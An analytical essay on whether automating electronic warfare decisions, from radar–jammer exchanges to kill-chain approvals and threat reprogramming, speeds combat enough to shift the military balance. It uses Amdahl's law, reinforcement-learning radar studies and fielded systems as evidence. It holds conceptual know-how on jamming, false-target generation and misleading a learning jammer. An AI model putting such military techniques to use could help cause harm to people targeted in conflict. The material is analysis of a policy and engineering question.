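# Whether automating decisions in electronic warfare speeds combat enough to change the balance between rival militaries

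## The claim that human decision time is the bottleneck

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to sense, jam or deceive an enemy's radars, radios and navigation, and to protect one's own. It developed alongside military radio and radar in the twentieth century. US doctrine divides it into three activities. Electronic support means listening to the enemy's transmissions to identify and locate their source. Electronic attack means jamming or deceiving the enemy's equipment. Electronic protection means keeping one's own emissions low and making one's equipment hard to jam. Radar jamming, for example, helps aircraft enter airspace an enemy defends (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2022).

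The EC-130H Compass Call, a US Air Force aircraft that jams communications, flies with a crew of 14, most of whom operate its electronic warfare systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Airborne Electronic Attack Programs*. Some officers, researchers and companies now believe that such operators are the slowest part of the system, and that the first side to automate their decisions will gain a decisive advantage.

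### A radar, a jammer and the time between them

A ground radar tracks an aircraft by sending out short pulses of radio energy and timing the echoes. An echo from an object 150 kilometres away returns after one thousandth of a second. The aircraft carries a receiver that picks up the same pulse, measures its frequency and compares it with a stored list of known radars. If the list marks that radar as a threat, the aircraft's jammer transmits noise on the same frequency and drowns out the echo. The radar then moves to a different frequency, so the jammer must either find the new one or spread its power thinly over every frequency the radar might use. Once the jammer finds the radar again, the exchange starts over.

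Each side repeatedly senses, interprets, chooses and acts. Military writers usually call this decision loop an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the American fighter pilot John Boyd.

Some exchanges between radars and jammers are already too fast for a human operator to take part in, so removing the operator would not speed them up. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) models a radar that changes frequency several times within a single pulse. Older designs changed frequency only between pulses, but a modern jammer can find a radar's frequency in tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second), well before a typical pulse ends. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, which is several million times longer.

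Human decisions add time in the slower loops around it. Someone may have to decide whether to jam, because a jammer's transmissions help the enemy find it. Someone has to work out what to do about a signal that is missing from the stored list. Someone may also have to decide whether to fire a missile at the radar. That last decision is part of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Electronic warfare receivers locate targets for one's own weapons, and jammers interrupt the enemy's kill chain by disrupting what the enemy can see or communicate.

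### Who makes the claim, and about what

The most direct statement of the claim for electronic warfare appeared in a trade magazine, the *Journal of Electromagnetic Dominance* (JED), in February 2026. James Spriet served in US Air Force signals intelligence and has since worked as a technical expert for several electronic warfare companies. In *Raven Whispers*, Spriet (2026) reviewed more than two dozen Pentagon research solicitations and concluded that the Pentagon is buying speed. "Human processing speed is now a vulnerability," he wrote. Of a possible war in 2030, he wrote, "Systems that require human reaction time will not survive contact."

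The column is also sales advice. Spriet tells companies to frame every proposal around time advantage and, if their product needs a human analyst, to explain why that will not create a delay an enemy can exploit. The column is therefore decent evidence of what buyers reward but weaker evidence of what wins battles. Spriet counts seven kinds of speed: sensing, processing, decision, effect, adaptation, acquisition and deployment. The last two concern how quickly the Pentagon buys and fields equipment. "Effect" depends largely on cheap expendable jammers arriving in large numbers, at a target price of $10,000 each. A force could improve these three kinds of speed without its operators making decisions any faster.

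Two of the documents behind the column support it less well than Spriet suggests. One is a Navy research topic calling for radio systems that can reconfigure themselves in under a second, a threshold he describes as the boundary between human and machine reaction times. The topic, Navy SBIR's *Dynamic Scheduler for Digital Signal Processing in Software Defined Radios* (2025), does not mention human reaction time. The delay the Navy wants to shorten is in the machine. A receiver has to share its processors among many signals, and the processors cannot compute anything while they reload. The Navy therefore wants the reload to be very short and asks bidders to plan for less than a thousandth of a second. It also warns that reprogramming too often can make the system behave chaotically and cut off the analysis of a complex signal midway.

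The other is Project Kaiju, a $150 million Air Force research programme that, according to Spriet, exists because human operators cannot process the signal environment fast enough. The Air Force's own description, which JED's *Air Force to Develop AI/ML EW Technologies Under Project Kaiju* (2021) quotes, begins with a different problem. A jammer built for one part of the spectrum may fail against air defences that combine radar with infrared and optical sensors. The Air Force also wanted equipment aboard the aircraft that could react to unknown signals in real time without relying on computers elsewhere. Such equipment would remove a dependence on a data link as well as on a person.

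The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published a more general version of the claim in a 2026 opinion essay. The writer argues that AI can shrink the observe and orient steps to almost nothing, but as long as a person has to decide, "the cycle runs at human speed". A rival willing to let the machine decide would run orders of magnitude faster. The evidence comes from computer security, where an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. On this argument, a defender who sends every repair to a human reviewer is too slow to keep up with the attacker.

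These figures show how fast attackers have become, but they don't separate the time defenders spend on human review from the time they spend testing, distributing and installing the repair. Applying the figures to radar also relies on an analogy. A disclosed software flaw remains until someone repairs it, whereas a radar can change its signal, move or switch off. The writer claims less than Spriet does, disclaiming "a blanket case for autonomy" and limiting the argument to a narrow class of decisions in which attackers have far outpaced defenders.

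Some academics make the claim too. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, predict that "humans will create bottlenecks in advanced AI-enabled kill chains", disputing the Pentagon's position that people working with AI will outperform either alone. They argue that as sensors and drones multiply, decisions will reach commanders faster than commanders can make them, and a backlog will form. They support this with psychology, a comparison to a speeding conveyor belt, and the account of a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who described spending about 20 seconds on each target. That figure shows how short a human review can become, but Hill and Gerras give no times for the other steps, so it cannot show that the review was the slowest one. Haigh and Andrusenko (2021), in *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, an article presenting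 their textbook of that name, favour letting AI make the choices because people cannot decide in the time available or weigh so many inputs and options. Cognitive electronic warfare systems classify unfamiliar signals, choose a response and learn from its effect during a mission. Haigh has also warned, in a remark reported in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, that unfamiliar emitters can kill in under a minute, which is ample time to press a button but leaves very little to analyse a signal nobody has seen before.

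Serving officers and officials use similar words for different delays. Colonel Leslie Gorman, who manages electronic warfare requirements for the US Army, said in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) that "everything has to be done at machine speed", and gave the example of a soldier swapping a connector or a circuit card by hand. "Speed wins" is also a heading in the AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, where it refers mostly to the speed of adoption. The Department of War (2026) wants the newest commercial AI models in soldiers' hands within 30 days of public release. It also orders its main AI projects to measure their operational cycle time, so combat tempo is also a concern, though a smaller one than the slogan implies.

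*90-Second War*, published on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes a person in the loop (someone who must approve each action) as "a bottleneck" once the loop runs fast enough. The 90 seconds in the title is analysts' projection, not a measured time. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* draws on Ukraine's experience with drones to call human cognition the limiting factor in AI-enabled warfare.

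### The four premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises.

1. Human decision is the slowest step in electronic warfare and in the kill chain.
2. Machines can take that step over without losing accuracy.
3. The side that completes the cycle faster wins more engagements.
4. The rival cannot match the speed or find a way to counter it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all four are true would be about 41 per cent.

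Proponents tend to argue mostly for the first premise and assume the others. The essay in The Cipher Brief is an exception on accuracy, since its writer concedes that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems does not yet exist. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, dissents on the value of speed. It predicts that command advantage will come less from speeding up individual decision cycles than from keeping people, machines and the commander's intent in step.

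The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proponents' case. Spriet writes that China's kill chain is becoming faster than America's, and that Chinese decision cycles already run at machine speed while American ones wait for a commander's approval. He attributes these claims to threat briefings and gives no figures. If he is right, automation would let the United States catch up. That might be reason enough to automate, but catching up is not the same as gaining a decisive advantage, and it assumes that a rival can match the speed.

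Even if all four premises held, the gain might not be worth the risk, because faster fighting may leave too little time to stop an escalation that neither side intended. In a memorandum that addresses risk in general, the Department of War told its staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its operators intend. The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk.

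### How much a faster decision can save

The first premise is the easiest to test, because it concerns time and time can be measured. Suppose a kill chain takes a total time *T*, and human decision takes up a fraction *p* of it. Make the decision *s* times faster and it takes *pT/s*. Everything else still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole chain:

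speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If decisions take 40 per cent of the time in a chain of steps, making them instant makes the whole chain only 1.67 times as fast, because the other steps still take as long as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of total time spent on the decision | Decision twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
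|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The size of *p* therefore matters far more than the speed of the machine. Making the decision ten times faster speeds up the chain a great deal in the bottom row of the table and almost not at all in the top row. Measuring how much faster software reaches a decision than a staff officer gives *s*, which is little help in estimating the effect on the whole chain without *p*.

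The value of *p* also depends on how much the other steps have already been shortened. If a chain takes 100 minutes and the decision takes 40 of them, making the decision instant cuts the total to 60. But if machines have first cut the other 60 minutes to 6, the chain takes 46 minutes, the decision accounts for 87 per cent of it, and making the decision instant speeds up the chain by a factor of 7.7. This second case is the most charitable reading of the essay in The Cipher Brief, which assumes that AI has already shrunk observing and orienting to almost nothing. On that assumption, the human is almost necessarily the bottleneck. Whether the assumption holds has to be checked for each kill chain, and some steps are hard to shorten because aircraft have to fly to where they are needed and data has to cross links that the enemy is trying to cut.

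The decision share, *p*, also depends on whether the weapon's flight time is counted. The usual measure, sensor-to-shooter time, runs from first detecting a target to firing at it. If that takes ten minutes, four of them spent on the decision, *p* is 40 per cent. Including a half-hour flight, roughly what a subsonic cruise missile needs to cover 400 kilometres, lowers *p* to 10 per cent. The longer measure is the relevant one for a target that can drive away before the weapon arrives.

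The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they often overlap. If a crew checks for friendly aircraft while the commander decides, and the check takes longer, a faster decision saves no time.

"Human decision time" can also cover several things: the moment of choosing, the hours analysts spend preparing the choice, and the wait for approval from someone with authority. Software can shorten the first two, but only a policy decision to delegate the authority or drop the requirement can shorten the third. Colonel Larry Fenner, then commander of the US Air Force wing that supplies electronic warfare data to more than 75 types of platform, described several sources of delay in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*. One was analysts' labour, which he hoped AI would reduce. He also named policy, data pipelines that differ between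 platforms, and the difficulty of getting recordings back across the Pacific in wartime, which a better algorithm would not solve.

### Latency, throughput and staff

Claims about speed often conflate three different gains. The first is lower latency, the time one decision or engagement takes from start to finish. The second is higher throughput, the number a force completes in a given period. The third is staff saved, or how many fewer people the force needs for the same work.

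If ten analysts each need 30 minutes to identify an unknown signal, latency is 30 minutes and throughput is 20 signals an hour. Hiring ten more analysts doubles throughput, but each signal still takes 30 minutes. If software instead lets five analysts handle the original 20 signals an hour, with each signal still taking 30 minutes, the force needs five fewer people but is no faster. The US Navy's jamming aircraft may be a similar case. The EA-6B Prowler had four seats. Its successor, the EA-18G Growler, has two, and the Navy rates its jamming as at least as good. The number of seats alone doesn't show whether the newer aircraft reacts more quickly.

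Evidence about throughput is regularly used to support claims about decision time. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026), retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his forces left a lot of information unused because they "didn't have the number of analysts", which is a shortage of throughput. The same article gives the Pentagon's figure for the war with Iran of 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. That rate would be the same whether each target had taken ten minutes or ten days to approve.

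The two measures are linked when work piles up, and in that case the proponents' argument is stronger than the simple formula suggests. Suppose 30 unknown signals an hour reach the ten analysts, who can handle 20. The backlog grows by ten an hour. After six hours, 60 signals are waiting, and a new one will wait three hours before anyone opens it, for a total latency of three and a half hours. If the analysts needed 20 minutes per signal instead of 30, they would have kept up from the start and finished the same signal in 20 minutes. Making the human step one and a half times as fast would therefore cut latency by a factor of more than ten. Hill and Gerras expect this situation. It arises only when decisions arrive faster than people can make them, though, and it has remedies besides full automation, including more staff and software that discards the signals nobody needs to see.

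### What would count as changing the balance

A faster kill chain changes one military's performance, but the balance between rival militaries depends on how their performance compares. That balance could shift in three ways.

Automation could allow a side to win a battle or a war it would otherwise have lost. Spriet makes this claim when he writes that a fight in 2030 could be "won or lost in the first hours". It is the largest of the claims and the hardest to support, because force size, geography, ammunition and much else also help decide a war.

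Automating these decisions could lower one side's losses without changing who wins. Losses are the most natural measure for electronic warfare, because much of the purpose of jamming is to bring aircraft home. An air force that loses 2 per cent of its aircraft on each mission has about 55 left out of 100 after 30 missions, while one that loses 1 per cent has about 74. A jammer that responds sooner to an unfamiliar radar might plausibly reduce the loss rate by that much, which would matter to a government deciding how long it could keep fighting.

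Automation could also change how willing governments are to fight. A government that expects to win quickly and with few losses may start a war it would otherwise have avoided, and one that no longer expects to win may back down without fighting. These decisions depend on what leaders believe about their own and the enemy's speed, and they can be wrong about both. Willingness to fight could change even if neither side becomes faster than the other, because two militaries with equally fast kill chains might each conclude that it is too dangerous to let the other fire first.

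## Decisions made by jammers and radars during a mission

In the quickest exchanges between radars and jammers, a person has little time to act. The radar in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, a simulation study, sends 1,000 pulses a second. Each pulse lasts 12 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the echo from an aircraft 100 kilometres away returns before the next pulse leaves. If an operator aboard that aircraft needs a quarter of a second to notice a change on a display and press a button, slightly longer than it takes just to react to a light, the radar sends 250 pulses in that time.

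Military radios that hop between frequencies pose the same problem. A radio that hops 100 times a second changes frequency 25 times during the operator's quarter-second reaction time, so someone tuning a jammer by hand would nearly always transmit on a frequency the radio had already left. Kulpa, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2017) say that current threats demand a reaction within one millisecond, which is the time between pulses for the radar above.

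Faster electronics eventually stop helping too, because radio signals take time to travel. If the path from an enemy radio to the jammer and on to the enemy's receiver is 30 kilometres longer than the direct path, the jamming arrives a tenth of a millisecond late even when the jammer responds instantly. That delay hardly matters against a radio that stays on each frequency for ten milliseconds. But a radio that hops 10,000 times a second has always changed frequency by the time the jamming arrives, so the jammer would have to guess the next frequency or cover many at once.

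Operators still make slower decisions, such as which radar to jam first when there isn't enough power to jam them all. According to *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026), a set of slides for radar and radio engineers, mission planning and equipment allocation take minutes to days. Detecting, classifying and countering a signal have to happen in seconds or less.

### How a jammer responds from a stored list

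Suppose an aircraft's mission data file, its loaded list of threats and responses, has an entry for a radar that works between 9.2 and 9.4 gigahertz and sends pulses of 10 to 14 microseconds about a millisecond apart. The aircraft's receiver picks up pulses at 9.3 gigahertz, each 12 microseconds long. It measures the direction they come from and separates them from the pulses of other radars. Once several have arrived at the listed interval, the processor finds the matching entry and reads the jamming technique stored with it, for example noise at 9.3 gigahertz. The jammer then transmits without anyone aboard choosing the response, because engineers chose it when they wrote the file.

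Most of the delay in this exchange comes from waiting for pulses. If the receiver needs five pulses to confirm the interval between them, it has to wait four milliseconds, and a faster processor cannot shorten that wait.

Noise hides an echo but also reveals that someone is jamming. A digital radio frequency memory allows a subtler response. It records the incoming pulse digitally and recreates it for the jammer to transmit. The copy matches the radar's own pulse, so the radar processes it as an echo. Delaying the copy by 10 microseconds makes a false aircraft appear 1.5 kilometres behind the real one, and shifting the copy's frequency slightly imitates a different speed.

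*A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) simulates a jammer that creates three to five false targets at once, some of which appear closer to the radar than the real aircraft. To make a false target appear closer, the jammer must send its copy before the radar's next pulse arrives, so it must predict when that pulse will come and on what frequency. The prediction fails if the radar changes frequency from pulse to pulse.

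Engineers automated these steps decades before modern machine learning. In the 1970s the US Air Force equipped aircraft with the AN/ALR-46, a digital warning receiver with a reprogrammable threat list, and engineers were already describing digital memories for jammers. Radars gained automatic defences in the same period. Wang and colleagues cite a 1979 paper on signal processing for radars that change frequency. When a signal is on the threat list, replacing the lookup with a neural network therefore removes no human delay, so *p* is zero in the speed-up formula and the speed-up is 1. A better classifier might still make fewer mistakes.

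Haigh uses this history to argue for more automation. According to Shephard, she objects to people who say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, arguing that the Kalman filter is already a form of machine learning. The filter, which dates from 1960, estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position and speed from noisy measurements and corrects the estimate after each new one. Her comparison shows that whether a system counts as "AI" is a poor test of whether to let it make decisions. It offers less reassurance about automated jamming, because a Kalman filter follows a model that engineers wrote and never has to devise a new way of jamming a radar.

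### What a cognitive system adds

A jammer that relies on a stored list has tailored responses only for the radars on it. Against any other radar, it can only use a general response, such as noise across a wide band. Specialists have to keep adding to the list, often in laboratories far from the front, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*.

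Cognitive electronic warfare tries to work out a response on the spot. The cycle in Haigh's slides begins with detection, as the older one does. The receiver picks pulses out of the background and groups them by emitter. The system then classifies each emitter, and it must label a signal that fits no known type as unfamiliar instead of forcing it into the nearest category.

Next the jammer infers what the emitter is being used for. A search radar typically sweeps past an aircraft every few seconds, while a tracking radar holds its beam on the target. If an unfamiliar radar stops sweeping and holds its beam on the aircraft, someone may be preparing to fire.

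The system then has to choose a response from far more combinations of settings than it could test. According to Haigh, a single transmitter and receiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings. Even ten settings with ten values each make ten billion combinations, which would take 116 days to test at one per millisecond. The software therefore has to measure how well a few combinations work and use those results to estimate how well the others would.

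After it transmits, the system compares the effect it expected with the effect it observed. It then adjusts its expectations and goes round again.

Haigh calls a system "cognitive" only if it keeps learning after deployment, which is the hardest capability to build. Deep neural networks usually need many examples, and Haigh states that they cannot learn from a single one during a mission. An enemy may save a radar's most dangerous mode for wartime, so a jammer could get only one example to learn from. To work around this, she proposes training a large network beforehand, freezing most of it and retraining only a small, fast part in flight. She also recommends building in physics and engineering knowledge so that the system has less to learn from data.

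Haigh describes a range of designs between a plain lookup and a fully cognitive system, and advises engineers to move along it in small steps. A jammer that uses machine learning to recognise signals but still picks its response from a list would fall in the middle. Companies can call such a jammer cognitive even if it has learned nothing in flight.

A cognitive system is unlikely to respond faster than one that uses a stored list of responses, because it has more to compute. But when the list has no suitable response, a cognitive system could find one during the same mission, without waiting for engineers on the ground to update the list.

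### Learning from reward

Researchers usually treat the problem as reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and favours those that have worked well. The *state* is the situation the software observes, the *action* is what it does next, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result.

Take a radar that can use three frequencies, A, B and C, against a jammer that always transmits noise on whichever frequency the radar used last. The state is the radar's last frequency and the action is its next one. Wang and colleagues give their radar a reward of +30 when the noise misses its signal completely and −100 when the noise covers it, so the same numbers will do here. The radar keeps a table of values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate how good action *a* is in state *s*. After each pulse it updates one entry:

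*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α be 0.5, let γ be 0 and start every entry at zero. The radar's last pulse was on A. It tries A again, the noise covers the pulse, and the entry for staying on A falls to −50. It tries B, gets through, and the entry for moving from A to B rises to 15. Once it has tried every combination, which takes at least nine pulses, the table looks like this:

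| Last frequency | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 15 | −50 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 15 | −50 |

From then on the radar changes frequency every time, and the jammer always misses. Learning this cost three jammed pulses.

If a radar cycles through three frequencies in a fixed order, a jammer that detects the pattern can hit every pulse. The radar could avoid this by choosing each frequency at random. Against any jammer that can cover only one frequency at a time, random choice gets two-thirds of the pulses through on average and requires no learning. A radar that learns to predict the jammer can get the remaining third through, but only while the jammer stays predictable.

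The table also grows quickly. The radar in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy* splits each pulse into four parts and picks one of three frequencies for each part, which gives 81 patterns. If the jammer reacts to the last two pulses, there are 6,561 possible states, and the table needs 531,441 entries. A deep Q-network, a common choice in this research, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the entries.

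### Two simulated radars that learn

How long such learning takes in practice depends heavily on what the radar's designers assume about the jammer. The opponent-aware study compared a deep Q-network with a new method that models the jammer explicitly. The new method counts what the jammer did after each recent sequence of pulses and uses the counts to predict the jammer's next move. It calculates how well each of the 81 patterns would do against that predicted move and chooses the better ones more often. A deep Q-network gets a score only for the pattern the radar sent, whereas the new method gains information about all 81 from every pulse.

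The researchers counted the pulses each method needed before the echo was consistently about twice as strong as noise and jamming combined, and averaged the counts over 1,000 simulated trials. The times below are those averages converted at 1,000 pulses a second.

| Jammer's behaviour | Deep Q-network | Method that models the jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from a fixed mix of patterns | 40,000 pulses (40 seconds) | 8 pulses (0.008 seconds) |
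| Follows a fixed rule based on the radar's last two pulses | 200,000 pulses (3 minutes 20 seconds) | 1,200 pulses (1.2 seconds) |
| Follows a similar rule with an element of chance | 1.2 million pulses (20 minutes) | 2,200 pulses (2.2 seconds) |

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, three times its starting distance from the radar. A deep Q-network that began learning when the aircraft appeared would probably finish after the engagement ended. Engineers could train it beforehand against a simulated jammer, but its performance would then depend on the real jammer behaving like the simulated one.

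The new method is quick enough to be useful, but the tests were easier than the problem a real radar would face. The eight-pulse result is the least impressive, because the jammer in that test never transmits on one of the three frequencies and the radar only has to find that frequency. The other two results depend on stronger assumptions. The radar starts with a complete list of the jammer's possible actions and can tell after every pulse which one the jammer took. It also looks at the right length of history, and the jammer never changes its rule.

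Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. When the radar had the list of jamming actions but no model of the jammer's rule, it needed 1,500 pulses to reach the target against the fixed mix and never reached it against the other two jammers. The mathematical guarantee also weakens with the square root of the number of possible histories. If the jammer's rule took in one more pulse, that number would grow at least 81 times and the guarantee would be at least nine times worse. A jammer that was itself learning would break the assumption of a fixed rule.

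Wang and colleagues' radar first identifies the type of jamming, then picks a response suited to it. It changes frequency to counter noise or simple false targets. To counter dense false targets, it sends a decoy pulse that lasts longer than the jammer listens, then sends the real pulse on another frequency. The classifier correctly identified 95.45 per cent of simulated signals of three types, compared with 93.69 per cent for the best of three older methods. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's abstract reports gains of 1.41, 2.5 and 14.51 percentage points over the older methods, while its results table implies gains of 3.75, 1.76 and 2.32.

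The deep Q-network that chose the responses converged after about 600 training episodes against each type of jamming. An older learning method took about 800 episodes against noise jamming and never converged against false targets. Wang and colleagues do not say how many pulses make up an episode, so readers cannot convert the episode counts into seconds.

Their simulated jammers are also easy to predict. Each aims at the frequency the radar used in the previous step, much like the jammer in the three-frequency example. An engineer who knew this could write a single rule, "always move well clear of the last frequency", and the radar would avoid the noise without any learning. A fairer test would compare the learning radar with one that follows a simple preset rule, and would also use a jammer that changes its behaviour in response to the radar.

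Researchers in China wrote both papers, and neither paper reports a trial with a real radar. The papers make a reasonable case that a radar could learn a predictable jammer's jamming pattern within a few seconds.

### A jammer cannot see the enemy's screen

The radars in these experiments have another advantage because they can measure their own reward. If jamming drowns out an echo, the radar's receiver registers it at once. A jammer can't measure its reward this way, because its transmission is meant to change what appears on an enemy's screen in a vehicle a hundred kilometres away.

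The jammer has to rely on indirect signs of whether its jamming worked. If the radar stops tracking the aircraft and goes back to searching, the jamming may have worked. The radar's crew may equally have handed the target to another radar, switched to an infrared camera, or shut the radar down because they feared a missile.

One such sign is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the jammer's software starts with a 50 per cent estimate that it has broken the radar's track. When the track is broken, the tracking signal disappears 80 per cent of the time. When it isn't, the signal disappears 40 per cent of the time for other reasons. Seeing the signal disappear once raises the estimate to only 67 per cent. The estimate would pass 95 per cent only after five such observations, all independent.

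An enemy can deliberately make the problem worse. If radar crews switch off their radars as often when jamming fails as when it works, the loss of signal doesn't indicate whether the jamming worked. Crews could also train a learning jammer to prefer an ineffective technique by switching off whenever it uses that technique.

Human operators have always faced the same uncertainty. Kulpa and colleagues describe them as building knowledge from the outcomes of many tests and missions. A machine can repeat this cycle far more often than a person can, but repetition helps only if the feedback is reliable. If the feedback is misleading, a system that updates its estimates every millisecond will assign high confidence to a wrong answer sooner than a person would.

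Engineers testing a jammer on a range can get feedback from range control, which they would not have over enemy territory. When the US Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve tested a jamming pod called Angry Kitten on the HC-130J, a rescue aircraft, engineers aboard used this feedback to change the pod's jamming techniques in mid-flight, Trevithick reports.

### What armed forces have fielded

Angry Kitten is a good guide to how far onboard learning has come, because its developers made early claims about machine learning. In 2013, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which developed the underlying technology, said the technology used novel machine learning to give "unprecedented levels" of adaptability, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force may put Angry Kitten in planes for electronic warfare edge*. The pod began as a training device that imitated enemy jammers. Defense.info's *From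 Red Air Trainer to Front-Line Jammer* (2026) describes a design that uses dedicated hardware for speed and software for the more complex decisions.

People still adapt the pod's software. During 30 test flights that ended in April 2023, engineers updated it within hours of seeing how it performed and confirmed the improvement in the air the next day, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. F-16 fighters first carried the pod in combat in 2026, in the war with Iran. Earlier tests on the F-16 had used files loaded before take-off.

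That April, Trevithick still called a system that adapts by itself mid-mission the "holy grail" of the field. TWZ's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves* had quoted an Air Force officer using the same phrase in 2020.

A few years ago, senior officers doubted cognitive electronic warfare. Colonel Joshua Koslov, who led the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing before Colonel Fenner, called it more a "buzzword" than a reality in Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). He expected a box that could reprogram itself to be "pretty far away". Fenner told a conference in November 2024 that no component on an aircraft could do everything his staff did on the ground, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. AI has improved greatly since then, so these remarks are weak evidence about the technology in late 2026. The wing had halved some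 of its reprogramming times by September 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), though people still built and tested the new signals.

In December 2024, the Navy declared the Next Generation Jammer, a pod for its Growler aircraft, ready for initial operations, according to Shephard's *US Navy Next-Generation Jammer approaches full-rate production*. The *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026 by the Pentagon office that judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), found that the pod jammed as well as the one it replaces, and in some cases better. But in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the report called the pod "currently not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because of reliability problems. Faster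 decisions would not fix those problems.

The EA-37B, the successor to the EC-130H Compass Call, finished its operational tests in July 2025. Experienced human crews operated it, mostly against threats that DOT&E's *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost* describes as less advanced. The chapter mentions software-defined radios but not machine learning. DOT&E planned to assess the aircraft's effectiveness in a classified report.

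Companies are still working towards more autonomy. L3Harris and Shield AI flew their DiSCO electronic warfare system on a drone in a live trial for the first time in July 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight*). After a first trial, squadrons are still some way from relying on the system.

On the public evidence, automatic responses from a stored list are in routine use, while systems that learn new responses during a mission are still in trials. Classified systems may be further ahead. The F-15's new electronic warfare suite passed its operational tests, but the Air Force declined to reveal its full capabilities on open ranges, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*. Still, the services publicise much smaller advances, such as updating a pod between flights, so it would be a little surprising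 if a self-learning jammer were in wide use without any public mention.

Testing may limit onboard learning as much as the technology does. A system that keeps learning after delivery is no longer the system that testers approved, so Haigh argues that they should examine how it learns as well as how it performs during the test. That requires a wide variety of unfamiliar signals, which test ranges lack. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more emitters of more kinds to imitate a modern enemy. For recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes, testers had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies, far too few to show how a jammer would cope with a radar it had never encountered.

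## Updating systems against a signal they have not met

When an aircraft meets a radar that is missing from its mission data file, people on the ground have to analyse the signal, devise a response and load it into fielded systems, a process the services call reprogramming. During the Cold War this could take weeks or months, because a recording had to go to a laboratory and the fix had to come back (DefenseScoop, *Air Force spectrum wing puts skills to the test*, 2024). People still do much of this work, so the case for automation is stronger here than in exchanges between radars and jammers, where machines already make the quickest decisions.

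### From a recording to a loaded file

Suppose an enemy keeps one radar mode switched off in peacetime and first uses it on the opening night of a war. An American fighter's receiver picks up pulses that match nothing in its file of known signals. Reprogramming can help only fighters that fly later.

Updating a system against a new signal first requires a usable recording of it. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues found in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, that some aircraft cannot record or store what their receivers pick up, and that some manufacturers' contracts restrict access to the data. A single aircraft may also pick up too little of the signal to analyse. How soon a recording can be made depends largely on when the enemy chooses to transmit.

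The recording then goes to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, home of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, or to another reprogramming centre. The communications link limits how quickly the update can be made. Colonel Koslov, then the wing's commander, said in 2023 that wartime data would run to terabytes and that no link could move it from the front fast enough, according to Breaking Defense. At 100 megabits a second, one terabyte takes 22 hours to send. If software on the aircraft could pick out the thousandth of the data that mattered, sending it would take 80 seconds. That selection is hard when a radar imitates commercial radio traffic, as some now can.

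Engineers at the centre compare the signal with databases of enemy, friendly and civilian emitters to work out whether it comes from a new radar, a known radar in a new mode, or something harmless. A shortage of human specialists limits how fast they can do this, and Vedula and colleagues found that some updates took months to reach the shared database.

The engineers then choose a response. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a manual with a supplement for one fighter wing, allows five: do nothing, change tactics, reprogram, modify the hardware or buy new hardware. Staff can meanwhile advise crews to fly around the radar, so crews are not defenceless if a new file is slow to arrive. If the engineers decide to reprogram, they have to describe the signal in terms the aircraft's receiver can recognise and select a jamming technique, and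 the speed of this step also depends on how fast skilled people can work.

Testing depends more on computing. Engineers run the new file against a simulated radar, but they have few test computers and the processors are slow, so files have to wait. In an emergency, the Air Force saves time by fielding a file before checking that it works with the equipment that units use to load and test it.

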